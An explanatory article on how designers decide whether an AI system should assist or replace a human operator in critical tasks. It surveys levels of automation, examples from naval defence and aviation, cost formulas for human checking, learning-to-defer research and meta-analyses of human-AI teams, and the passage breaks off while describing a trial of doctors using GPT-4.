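# When AI should take over a critical task instead of assisting the operator

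## What is the difference between assisting an operator and replacing one?

Flying an aircraft, driving a car, diagnosing an illness and running a power plant are critical tasks because a single mistake can kill people. The operator is the person who performs or supervises the task, whether trained or not. An artificial intelligence (AI) system assists the operator when it informs, warns or recommends while the operator decides and acts. This is called decision support. The system replaces the operator when it decides and acts without needing anyone's approval, which is called a takeover. Which of the two is safer depends on the operator, the time available and the sort of mistakes the machine makes. Many real systems fall somewhere between the two.

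"Automation" covers everything from assisting an operator to replacing one. *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, proposes as a rule of thumb for the cockpit that automation is any device that partially or fully does something the pilot used to do. It advises readers to think of automation as a continuum.

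### One warship, three settings

Aegis, the American naval air-defence system, can operate at several points on the continuum between assisting an operator and replacing one. It covers everything "from detection to kill" (U.S. Navy, *AEGIS Weapon System*, 2021), and its radar can track more than 100 targets while guiding missiles. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a handbook chapter on dividing work between people and computers, lists three modes. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In "automatic special" mode, the system prepares the weapon automatically, for instance when an enemy aircraft comes within a set range, but a person has to press the fire button. In fully automated mode, the ship's defences fire without operator intervention, because a person might not complete the necessary actions in time.

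The ship, the radar and the missiles are the same in all three modes. Even in the third, a person has made decisions beforehand. The ship's commander sets what the Navy calls doctrine, the rules that fix how Aegis will behave in combat. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that the designers kept this rule base small and "non-expert" so that mission planners can understand what the rules will do. The researchers still thought the rules might interact in unforeseen ways.

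According to ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy report on military AI, several weapons that states have fielded for decades can, in certain set circumstances, pick their own targets and fire on them without anyone authorising each shot. These include Aegis, the Patriot missile system and the Phalanx gun.

### The ten levels of automation

The best-known way of describing such settings comes from under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and they set out a scale of ten levels of automation, running from no help to a machine acting alone. In plain words, and following a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992, the levels are these:

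1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lays out all the possible actions.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It carries out its recommendation unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
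9. It acts, and the computer determines whether the person hears of it.
10. It decides and does everything, without regard to the person.

Levels 2 to 4 are decision support. Aegis in automatic special mode is at level 5, where Inagaki places any scheme in which the machine carries out the preparatory steps and a human gives final approval. Its fully automated mode is at level 7 or higher, where he places schemes that need no human initiation or intervention.

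Takeover begins at level 6, where final authority leaves the person. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because they are distracted, confused or busy with another target, the missile stays in its launcher at level 5 but launches at level 6. Inaction at level 5 may lose the ship if the approaching aircraft is hostile, while inaction at level 6 kills the passengers if it is an airliner. Many designers hold as a rule that a human must keep final authority, and Inagaki observes that any system at level 6 or above breaks this rule.

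Sometimes the computer should clearly act by default if the operator does not respond. Inagaki's example of level 6 is a ground-collision avoidance system for combat aircraft. When the computer predicts that the aircraft will hit the terrain, it first gives a "pull-up" warning. It does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard, but if the pilot does not respond, it takes control and flies the escape manoeuvre. Asking for approval would be useless because the system is meant for cases where the pilot does not respond.

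*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) makes the same distinction in military terms. It calls a system semi-autonomous, with a "human in the loop", if the system stops after each task and waits for approval. If the system continues until someone halts it, the paper calls this supervised autonomy, with a "human on the loop". The difference matters to Scharre because it affects damage potential, which is how much harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it. Damage potential depends on how hazardous the task is and how long the correction takes. A person can stop a system that waits for approval before each new action, but one that does not wait can repeat its mistake while the operator is still working out that something is wrong. In the worst case, where nobody can intervene, an autonomous weapon could keep engaging the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

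The argument is sound only if the operator actually judges each request. An operator who approves everything at level 5 stops the system no more often than an absent operator would at level 6. Likewise, a two-second veto window gives the operator no real veto if the display takes five seconds to understand. The level printed in a manual therefore describes the system's formal authority, and its real authority may be a level or two higher.

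Much of the evidence on this question concerns supervised mode, in which the system proposes or acts and a person must catch and correct its errors. This mode includes both assistance, as when a radiologist signs off an AI's reading, and replacement, as when a driver keeps hands near the wheel of a car that steers itself. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) remarked that automation was creating a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

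The same level number can mean different things on different scales. On McDaniel's 1988 scale, which also has ten levels, a level 6 system needs the pilot's consent to act, whereas on Sheridan's it acts unless the operator vetoes it.

### Four functions, each with its own level

A single number for the level of automation also leaves out a lot about a system that does several things. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can pick a different level for each.

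In airliners, for example, the collision-avoidance system TCAS gathers information about nearby traffic and works out by itself whether there is a risk of collision. If there is, it recommends a manoeuvre, such as "climb, climb, climb", which the pilots are supposed to begin within five seconds. Inagaki puts the recommendation at level 4, because pilots may disregard it when they are certain that it is wrong. TCAS is not connected to the controls, so the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. The system is therefore highly automated in gathering and analysing information, but only modestly automated in choosing and carrying out the manoeuvre.

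A committee of the US National Research Council recommended a different mixture for air traffic control. It wanted a high level of automation in gathering and analysing information, which radar and weather systems already mostly did, but wanted human controllers to keep most of the decisions. Pilots carry out those decisions and leave much of that work to the autopilot, so the human decision comes between two stages done largely by machines.

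A machine that only gathers information can still do harm by withholding some of it from the operator. For example, if an engine catches fire during takeoff, the sensors detect it, but the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the crew must commit to taking off. The designers judged that an alarm at that moment would do more harm than good, and they may well be right, but the crew cannot weigh a fact that the system has withheld. The same applies to any AI tool that sorts, ranks or summarises information before a person sees it.

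There can be a case for automating only the last function, carrying out the action. In 1995 a Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilots had reacted at once to a terrain warning and applied maximum thrust, but the speed brakes they had extended for the descent were still out. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash. The pilots would still have made the decision to climb, and the mechanism would only have retracted the brakes that were working against it.

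Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode*, call the levels "contentious", partly because they leave out how the person and the machine work together. Their study uses three modes: automation, augmentation (the AI supports a human decision) and collaboration (each side builds on what the other has just contributed). A doctor who argues through a diagnosis with a chatbot is collaborating in this sense, and it is hard to say what level that is. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher's critique of models based on levels and functions, agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. The scale is still useful for describing who holds authority, but it is a poor guide to how people will use that authority.

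### Who does what, and when

The classic guide to which functions should go to the machine is a list that Paul Fitts edited in 1951. It is nicknamed MABA-MABA, for "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

| People do better | Machines do better |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
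| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgment | |

The table describes machines of the early 1950s, and some entries are out of date. For example, long-term storage of large amounts of information is hardly a human strength now. But the objections that Inagaki collects would apply even to an updated table. Price and Sharit found the list too general and lacking in numbers. Sheridan added that using it requires data about the particular context, which mostly do not exist. A hospital cannot tell from the claim that people are "better at judgment" whether a particular nurse judges a particular kind of case better than a particular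 program. Sheridan wanted to keep the facts about what people and machines each do well but stop treating the comparison as a contest, since the two complement each other.

Designers also divide work in two other ways that ignore human abilities. Some automate whatever technology can automate and leave people the rest, which may be the hardest parts of the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony in 1983. Others automate a function only where a machine costs less than a worker.

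All these methods assign functions permanently. But operators tire, and someone who performs a function well in a quiet hour may be unable to do it under time pressure. Inagaki therefore proposes asking "who does what and when". Airline pilots already work this way. They usually steer the aircraft and control its altitude themselves during takeoff, may hand altitude to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. A designer who had to assign each of these two functions permanently to the pilot or the automation would have four options, none of them practical.

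When control is traded, the person and the machine pass a function back and forth, and only one of them is responsible for it at any moment. Under shared control, both work on the same function at once. Power steering extends the driver's strength, and a lane-keeping system takes over some of the effort by adding a little torque to the wheel. The person and the machine can also split the function, as when the driver steers and the car holds its speed. Whether traded or shared control is better for cars is still disputed, and *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) treated the question as a debate about the pitfalls of automation.

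Trading control requires someone to decide when to switch, a problem that sharing control largely avoids. If the operator decides, he or she has to do so when busiest. Rouse, an early researcher in the field, pointed out in 1988 that a person with enough attention to spare for instructing and monitoring an aid could probably do the task with little or no help. If the computer decides, the operator has to watch for mistaken switches.

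A hand-back is the return of control from the machine to a person, and it usually happens when the machine fails or reaches its limits. Inagaki describes pilots who have programmed an automatic landing when a controller tells them that strong winds have closed off that approach. They must come in from the other side, over mountains, to a runway without the equipment for automatic landings, so they lose the automation just as the flying becomes hard.

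### Names for what goes wrong

An operator who is handed back a task may be "out of the loop", meaning that they have lost track of the situation, or lost the skill to act, because the machine has been doing the task. One example is a driver who looks up from a film to find the car braking for something the driver hasn't seen. Irons and colleagues write that someone who has been excluded from a process until then may lack the awareness needed to correct it. Intermediate levels of automation are attractive partly because of this worry. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes them as a way to keep operators involved, where designers had traditionally given a task either to the human or to the machine. Scharre uses "out of the loop" differently, for a person who cannot intervene at all, however well informed.

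Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself, as when a doctor reads the AI's result for a scan and barely looks at the scan. It can cause commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, as when a nurse gives an incorrect dose that the software recommended. It can also cause omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a driver fails to brake because no warning sounded.

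In these examples the operator might have known better by looking. By contrast, a hidden error is one the operator cannot detect from the display in the time available. If a pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading and the control room has no second gauge, the plant will look healthy to even the most conscientious operator. With another gauge, or an hour to send someone to the pipe, the error would no longer be hidden to the same operator. Whether an error is hidden therefore depends on the display and the time available as much as on the machine, and often on the operator's knowledge, because an expert may notice an oddity that means nothing to a novice.

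Two rates measure how well a person supervises a machine. The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the person corrects. The wrongful override rate is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the person replaces with wrong ones. Say an AI reads 1,000 scans and gets 950 right. If the doctor checking it corrects 30 of the 50 errors, her catch rate is 60 per cent. If she also changes 19 of the 950 correct readings to wrong ones, her wrongful override rate is 2 per cent.

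## How can the choice be calculated?

The simplest calculation compares how much harm the operator and the machine are each likely to do if given the same job. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) made this comparison for failure detection, in which a person or a machine watches a system for failures. The watcher can make two kinds of mistake, a miss (not noticing a real failure) and a false alarm (reacting to a failure that does not exist).

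### The expected-value rule

Let p be the probability of a failure, m the share of failures that the watcher misses, and f the share of normal situations in which the watcher raises a false alarm. C(miss) and C(false alarm) are the costs of the two mistakes. The watcher's expected loss, meaning the average loss over many situations, is

p · m · C(miss) + (1 − p) · f · C(false alarm)

The designer calculates the loss for the person and for the machine, then gives the task to whichever has the smaller loss. Sheridan and Parasuraman also count the benefits of correct decisions. The formula includes these benefits if the loss from each wrong decision is measured as the full difference in value between that decision and the right one.

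Suppose the cooling in a plant fails on 1 day in 100. The operator misses 10 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal days. An automatic detector misses 2 per cent of failures but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of normal days. A miss costs $1,000,000 and an unnecessary shutdown costs $10,000.

| Expected loss per day | Operator | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| From misses | 0.01 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $1,000 | 0.01 × 0.02 × $1,000,000 = $200 |
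| From false alarms | 0.99 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $99 | 0.99 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $495 |
| Total | $1,099 | $695 |

The detector should take over the task because nearly all of its mistakes have minor consequences, even though it is wrong on about 5 per cent of days and the operator on only about 1 per cent.

If the cooling fails on only 1 day in 1,000, the operator's expected loss falls to about $200 a day and the detector's to about $520, so the operator should keep the job. With the same error rates, the detector becomes the better choice once failures are more frequent than about 1 day in 200. The designer can ignore the costs and the probability of failure only when one candidate has both fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

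*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the same reasoning to a real plant that handles milk. An alert tells the control-room operator that a container is empty, and the operator can start cleaning it or go and check it first. Checking an empty container wastes 750 shekels, while cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040. If the operator also thinks the container is empty, the probability that it is empty is 0.99997. Checking then has an expected cost of almost 750 shekels, compared with about 0.14 for cleaning straight away.

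The operator should start the cleaning even when they suspect that the alert is false, because the alert is much more reliable than their own impression. With these costs, going to look is worthwhile only if the chance of a false alert is above about 13 per cent. The system is formally decision support, but an operator who follows the best strategy always follows the machine's advice and, on the paper's measure, has zero responsibility for the outcome.

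Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. The expected-value formula treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths as equal to one certain death, which a regulator might reasonably refuse to do. It also leaves out speed, and a correct decision to abort a takeoff doesn't help if the pilot makes it too late.

### When a person checks the machine

Sheridan and Parasuraman's method can also compare modes of automation. The formulas below extend the same idea to supervised mode, but they are not Sheridan and Parasuraman's own.

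Let e be the AI's error rate, c the person's catch rate and w the wrongful override rate. The AI errors that the person misses make up e(1 − c) of all cases, and the correct answers that the person spoils make up (1 − e)w. The joint error rate is therefore

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose an AI has an error rate of 5 per cent, and the person checking it catches 40 per cent of its errors but wrongly overrides 1 per cent of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, the AI makes 50 errors. The person corrects 20 of them but changes 9.5 of the 950 correct answers to wrong ones, which leaves 39.5 errors. The check therefore lowers the error rate from 5 per cent to 3.95 per cent.

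Now the AI improves until its error rate is 1 per cent, and the person checks exactly as before. In 1,000 cases the AI makes 10 errors. The person corrects 4 of them but spoils 9.9 correct answers, which leaves 15.9 errors. The joint error rate is 1.59 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the AI alone, so the person's checking now adds more errors than it removes.

The check breaks even when the errors it removes equal the errors it adds, which is when ec = (1 − e)w. Solving for e gives

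e = w / (c + w)

With these rates, the break-even error rate for the AI is 0.01 / 0.41, or about 2.4 per cent. If the AI errs less often than that, the check does more harm than good.

| Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 2.4% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.2% |
| 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| 40% | 5% | 11% |

Once an AI is accurate enough, a human checker can make the results worse even by catching every error. If the checker also spoils 1 per cent of the correct answers, this happens when the AI is wrong less than about 1 per cent of the time. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a person who catches 40 per cent of the errors must spoil no more than about 1 in 2,500 correct answers to avoid making things worse. As AI systems improve, a useful checker increasingly needs to know when to leave an answer alone.

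The operator's check is less useful when the display hides some of the AI's errors. If it hides all of them, the operator catches none and can only add mistakes. If it hides half, an operator who would catch 80 per cent of the visible errors catches only 40 per cent of all errors.

So far every error has counted the same. Let A be the cost of an AI error that the person catches, and B the cost of an error that the person introduces. The check pays if ecA is greater than (1 − e)wB, and the break-even becomes

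e = wB / (cA + wB)

The AI's errors might be missed tumours, while the doctor's wrongful overrides lead only to an unnecessary second scan. If a missed tumour is ten times as harmful as an unnecessary scan, the break-even error rate for the AI falls from 2.4 to about 0.25 per cent. Checking the AI with the 1 per cent error rate is then worthwhile, even though the doctor still adds more errors than she removes.

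Unequal costs can also raise the break-even. Suppose that a safety system sometimes shuts a plant down needlessly, and that an operator sometimes overrides a shutdown that was needed. If the needless shutdown costs a tenth as much as the wrongful override, the break-even rises to 20 per cent. An AI often makes both minor and serious errors, so it is worth calculating the break-even separately for each of its outputs. A hospital might find that its doctors should second-guess the AI when it says that a scan is clear, but not when it refers the patient to a specialist.

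The calculation should also count the person's time. In the example with the 5 per cent error rate, the check prevents a net 10.5 errors in 1,000 cases. If each check takes five minutes, the person spends about eight hours for each error avoided. That may be worthwhile for avoiding an error about a tumour but not for avoiding a spelling mistake.

Whether supervision appears to reduce errors also depends on what it is compared with. If a person working without any AI would be wrong in 8 per cent of cases, supervising the better AI reduces this to 1.59 per cent, but the AI alone would be wrong in only 1 per cent. A trial that compares people with and without the AI cannot reveal this, because it has no group in which the AI works alone. Experiments are needed to measure the catch rates people actually achieve.

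### Evidence counted twice

In decision support, the person often combines the AI's recommendation with other evidence instead of just accepting or rejecting it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, model how this can go wrong. They split the benefit of assistance into two parts:

benefit = marginal value of the AI's information − behavioural penalty

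The marginal value of the AI's recommendation is how much it would reduce the expected loss of an ideal decision-maker who already knew everything the person knows. The behavioural penalty is the loss from the person badly combining the recommendation with what they already know. If the penalty is larger than the marginal value, the person would decide better without the AI.

The mistake they study is correlation neglect, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly come from the same source. For example, a doctor thinks a patient has a 10 per cent chance of a disease, and then a blood test multiplies the odds by six, which raises the chance to 40 per cent. An AI that has seen only the same blood test also reports that the disease is likely. The doctor's estimate should stay at 40 per cent, because the report adds no new evidence. But if the doctor treats the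 report as fresh evidence and multiplies the odds by six again, the estimate rises to 80 per cent.

In the model, the best arrangement depends on how capable the AI is and on the overlap, which is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When the overlap is low, even a weak AI helps the person, and a much better AI does best alone. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes the person perform worse, so the person does better without it until it improves. When the overlap is high, assistance is never best, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves.

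The high-overlap case is a good argument against assuming, as designers often do, that decision support is a safe step towards takeover. However, the result that AI alone eventually performs better depends on people not improving at using the AI. A doctor can avoid the double counting by asking what the recommendation is based on. The mathematical model also assumes that people neglect correlation, and doesn't measure how much a particular group of doctors does so.

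### Dividing the work case by case

The operator and the machine can share a task by each taking some of the cases. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) divided cases this way in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*. Their image classifier checked photographs of the back of the eye for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can blind people with diabetes. They judged both the classifier and individual doctors against grades that several doctors had agreed on after discussing each image.

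The best division of the photographs between the doctors and the algorithm brought the error rate down to about 3.5 per cent. The algorithm's own error rate was about 4 per cent and the doctors' about 5.5 per cent, so someone comparing only those two averages would have replaced the doctors altogether.

This worked for two reasons. First, the algorithm's errors were unevenly spread. On about 5 per cent of the images, the doctors were less likely to make an error than the algorithm, so those were the images to give the doctors. Second, each image the algorithm took over freed some of the doctors' time. If the algorithm handles half of the images, twice as many doctors can look at each remaining image for the same total effort.

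To divide the images, the researchers gave each one a triage score:

triage score = expected human error − expected algorithm error

The researchers sorted the images by this score and gave the algorithm those at the top, where it had the greatest advantage. They tried different cut-off points to see how many images it should take. In practice the two expected errors are predictions, which came from two additional neural networks. Results were much better when the researchers used the true differences instead, and they suggested that improving the predictions might be worth more than further small improvements to the diagnosis itself.

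They also allowed for a planner who regards an algorithm's error as worse than a doctor's, by multiplying the algorithm's errors by a weight. Sorting the images revealed a group, 44 per cent of the total, on which the algorithm made no errors, so its weighted errors there remain zero however large the weight. A hospital could therefore strongly prefer human judgment and still automate those images, provided that the absence of errors in the test carries over to the clinic.

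In what computer scientists call "learning to defer", a system learns which cases to pass to a person. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) developed methods for this. The idea is to send each case to whichever of the two is expected to do better on it, so a case being difficult for the AI isn't enough reason to pass it on. An AI with a 70 per cent chance of being right should keep the case if the doctor's chance is only 60 per cent, but an AI with a 95 per cent chance should pass it on if the doctor's is 99 per cent.

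This requires much more data than comparing averages. Both the person and the AI must have attempted a large number of past cases for which the right answer is known. Allocating the doctors' time well also requires knowing how much their error falls when they spend longer on a case or ask for a second opinion. Raghu and colleagues had several doctors' grades for every test image. A hospital that keeps one diagnosis per patient and never learns whether it was right could not do the same calculation.

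The AI's stated confidence may be wrong, so it is not a reliable substitute for a separate estimate of its error probability. An AI is well calibrated if it is right about 90 per cent of the time when it reports 90 per cent confidence. Raghu and colleagues described deep neural networks as well known to be poorly calibrated, and they had to construct a separate estimate of their algorithm's error probability. If an AI reports 99 per cent confidence on cases it gets right only 90 per cent of the time, it will keep those cases even when they should go to a doctor who is right 95 per cent of the time. Confident errors are the most dangerous kind here because no person reviews those cases.

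An AI's confidence can be useful even when it is poorly calibrated. In the eye study, a simple uncertainty score taken from the algorithm's own output was enough to improve on both the doctors and the algorithm, because the score only had to put the images in roughly the right order. The calibration results are from 2019 and may not hold for current systems, but anyone who wants to rely on a system's confidence can test it on cases with known answers.

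The person often decides what to hand over, but may not be able to tell which cases the AI handles well. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) studies a user who delegates whole categories of cases that look the same to her and does not review the AI's work. Suppose the AI has an error rate of 1 per cent on four-fifths of the cases in a category and 20 per cent on the rest, an average of 4.8 per cent. A user with an error rate of 3 per cent on all of them would sensibly keep the whole category. If she could recognise the fifth that the AI handles badly and keep only those cases, the combined error rate would be 1.4 per cent.

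### Taking control back from an AI agent

A scan is finished once someone has read it, but an AI agent works through a long task in many steps and can build on its own mistakes. For example, a programming agent that misunderstands one test may edit the wrong file and then misread the results of that edit. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models when a person should let such an agent work alone and when to step in.

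The model has two regimes. In the human-directed regime, the AI makes suggestions, and a person chooses what to do and how much effort to spend on checking. In the autonomous regime, the AI chooses the actions, with only a small automatic safeguard. The AI does not learn or change during the task.

Errors arrive as a Hawkes process, a mathematical model in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks:

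current error rate = baseline rate + the fading effects of past errors

The model includes two kinds of error, false beliefs about the project and invalid actions, and either kind can lead to more of both. In the simulation, a false belief that arises while the AI works alone roughly doubles the rate of further false beliefs, from 0.35 to about 0.75 per unit of time. About four-fifths of that increase disappears within one time unit. Checking weakens the effects of past errors but does not lower the baseline error rate, so even the most careful supervisor cannot prevent every error.

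The supervisor's policy aims to make the following as large as possible:

final quality + progress along the way − operating and checking costs − instability − the cost of changing control

"Instability" here measures how much the project's quality fluctuates, including sudden losses from errors. Whoever is responsible for the project decides how heavily to penalise it. The best policy is too complicated to write down, so the researchers trained a policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many policies in simulation and keeps what earns the most reward.

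The trained policy did better than either fixed arrangement. When the AI started in control, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. When the person started in control, the policy scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the person in control throughout. The memory of when errors had occurred was essential to the second result. Without it, the same learning method scored −97.2, worse than never delegating.

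The share of time the person should be in control depended strongly on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, the person's share was 0.9 per cent if past errors had half their standard effect, 46 per cent at the standard effect and 74 per cent at one and a half times the standard. The person's share fell from 76 to 14 per cent as the fixed cost of human control rose from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value.

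Keeping the person in control throughout gave the highest final quality and the lowest instability, but also the highest cost. The case for letting the AI work alone in this model therefore rests on the cost of human attention. That is a good reason to delegate routine programming, but a much weaker one to delegate a task where a mistake can kill people. This result also follows largely from the model's assumption that the person is reliable and their checking works.

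Yan and colleagues also assumed that the supervisor sees every error as soon as it happens. They note that errors noticed late could accumulate before anyone took control, which might make continuous supervision more valuable. The model isn't meant for emergencies, because the supervisor can set how quickly a change of control is likely to happen but not exactly when. The researchers say that critical incidents may need an immediate override.

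All of these results come from simulation. The evidence that real agents' errors cluster is suggestive but limited. The researchers examined 163 sessions of programming agents from five software projects and 950 runs on a benchmark of multi-step tasks. In both, a model that accounted for earlier errors predicted later ones better than a model that did not. But the test portion of the programming data contained only 52 errors, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory and their labels provisional. They also cite an experiment by Sinha and colleagues (2026) in which earlier errors in a model's context made its later steps less accurate, except in variants that reasoned before answering. If that holds more widely, errors may cluster less in systems that reason first.

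### Where the rates come from

Every formula above needs error rates that are often unknown, which was also Sheridan's complaint about the Fitts list. If an AI is wrong in 1 per cent of cases, a hospital needs about 5,000 cases with known answers to find 50 errors. Even then, if a doctor catches 20 of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be from about 26 to 54 per cent. With a wrongful override rate of 1 per cent, the break-even ranges from 3.7 down to 1.8 per cent.

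*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) makes this problem part of the calculation. It looks for rules that send as few AI answers as possible to experts for review and release the rest, while still meeting the experts' standard of quality. It then derives the minimum human effort that safe delegation requires, which depends on how good the AI is. Experts must therefore do some work before an organisation can know whether delegation will save them time.

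The rates also change after someone has measured them. Operators get tired, sensors wear out, and a hospital may start to treat a different population of patients. People may not notice when a machine gets worse, especially if it has a good record. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* analyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid whose reliability could fall by 5 or 10 per cent without warning. They were less likely to report a small decline if the aid had started at 90 per cent reliability than if it had started at 75.

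The most awkward problem is that the rates depend on the arrangement. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled a person who investigates when an automatic monitor raises an alert. Designers usually set the monitor's threshold to give the best detection and false-alarm rates for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this does not give the best performance for the two together, because the person's way of monitoring interacts with the threshold.

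Learning to defer has a similar weakness. Amin and colleagues point out that it treats the person's way of deciding as fixed. But a doctor who receives only the cases the AI passes on sees a different mix of patients than before, and may begin to judge them differently.

The same applies to the joint error formula, where the AI's error rate fell from 5 to 1 per cent while the person's catch rate stayed at 40 per cent. With fewer errors to find, the person might well become less alert. If the catch rate fell to 20 per cent, the joint error rate would be 1.79 per cent instead of 1.59, and the AI would have to be wrong almost 5 per cent of the time before the check was worth having.

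## Does a person who checks an AI improve on the AI alone?

A person who checks an AI usually does not improve on the AI alone if the AI is more accurate than the person. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that tested the person, the AI and the pair on the same task.

The search covered studies from January 2020 to June 2023 and returned 5,126 papers. To qualify, a paper had to describe, in English, an original experiment in which people worked with an AI on a task. It also had to give figures for the human alone, the AI alone and the pair, with the number of participants and the spread of their scores. The 74 papers that qualified contained 106 experiments. These yielded 370 effect sizes (measured differences in performance) because many experiments tried several versions of the AI or measured performance in several ways.

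Vaccaro and colleagues say a human-AI pair shows "human augmentation" if it beats the human alone, and "synergy" if it beats both the human alone and the AI alone. Augmentation is a sufficient standard if the law or ethics rules out a takeover, but anyone choosing between supervised mode and takeover has to check for synergy.

The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, the human-AI pairs scored 0.64 higher than the humans alone but 0.23 lower than the human or the AI, whichever did better alone. On a test with a typical spread of 10 points, the pairs would score 6.4 points higher than the human alone and 2.3 points lower than the better of the two.

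| Experiments | Pair compared with the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Human better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creative tasks is estimated from only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although results were significantly better on creative tasks than on decisions. Most critical tasks are decisions anyway. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so these results are directly relevant to supervised mode.

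### Fake reviews and birds

In one of the experiments, the same AI accuracy produced opposite results. The participants for each task came from the same pool and used the same interface. They saw the AI's prediction for each item and, in some cases, a description of how accurate the AI was on items of that type.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
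| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In 100 hotel reviews, the AI makes 27 mistakes and the pair makes 31, so people must have introduced four more mistakes than they corrected. For example, they might have corrected 10 of the AI's 27 mistakes and changed 14 of its 73 correct answers to wrong ones. In 100 bird photographs, the AI also makes 27 mistakes but the pair makes only 10, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's mistakes, a catch rate of at least 63 per cent.

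Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. People who do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews have no good basis for overruling a machine that does much better. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known. The AI's mistakes about birds may also have been easier to spot than its mistakes about reviews.

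People paired with an AI have also done worse than the AI alone in baggage screening, face matching and simulated sports betting, according to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article by psychologists who study decision aids. The article gives three reasons. People responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, they underestimate the AI's accuracy even after seeing the statistics, and they trust human judgment more than a machine's.

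### The same pattern with newer AI

The technology in the 2024 analysis is out of date, since most of the AI it covered was not generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI alone, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and do the calculations. By 26 October 2026 the agents had included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

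The human-AI pairs again beat the humans alone, by 0.53, and again fell short of the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.35 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). This interval overlaps heavily with the earlier one, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall is 0.20.

There are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the AI in them is likely to be older than the systems people use now. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a measurement of the AI alone, so most experiments on working with generative AI still don't show whether the person was needed.

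### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 American doctors, run at the end of 2023. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference works and search engines, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). Graders who did not know who had written each answer marked the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

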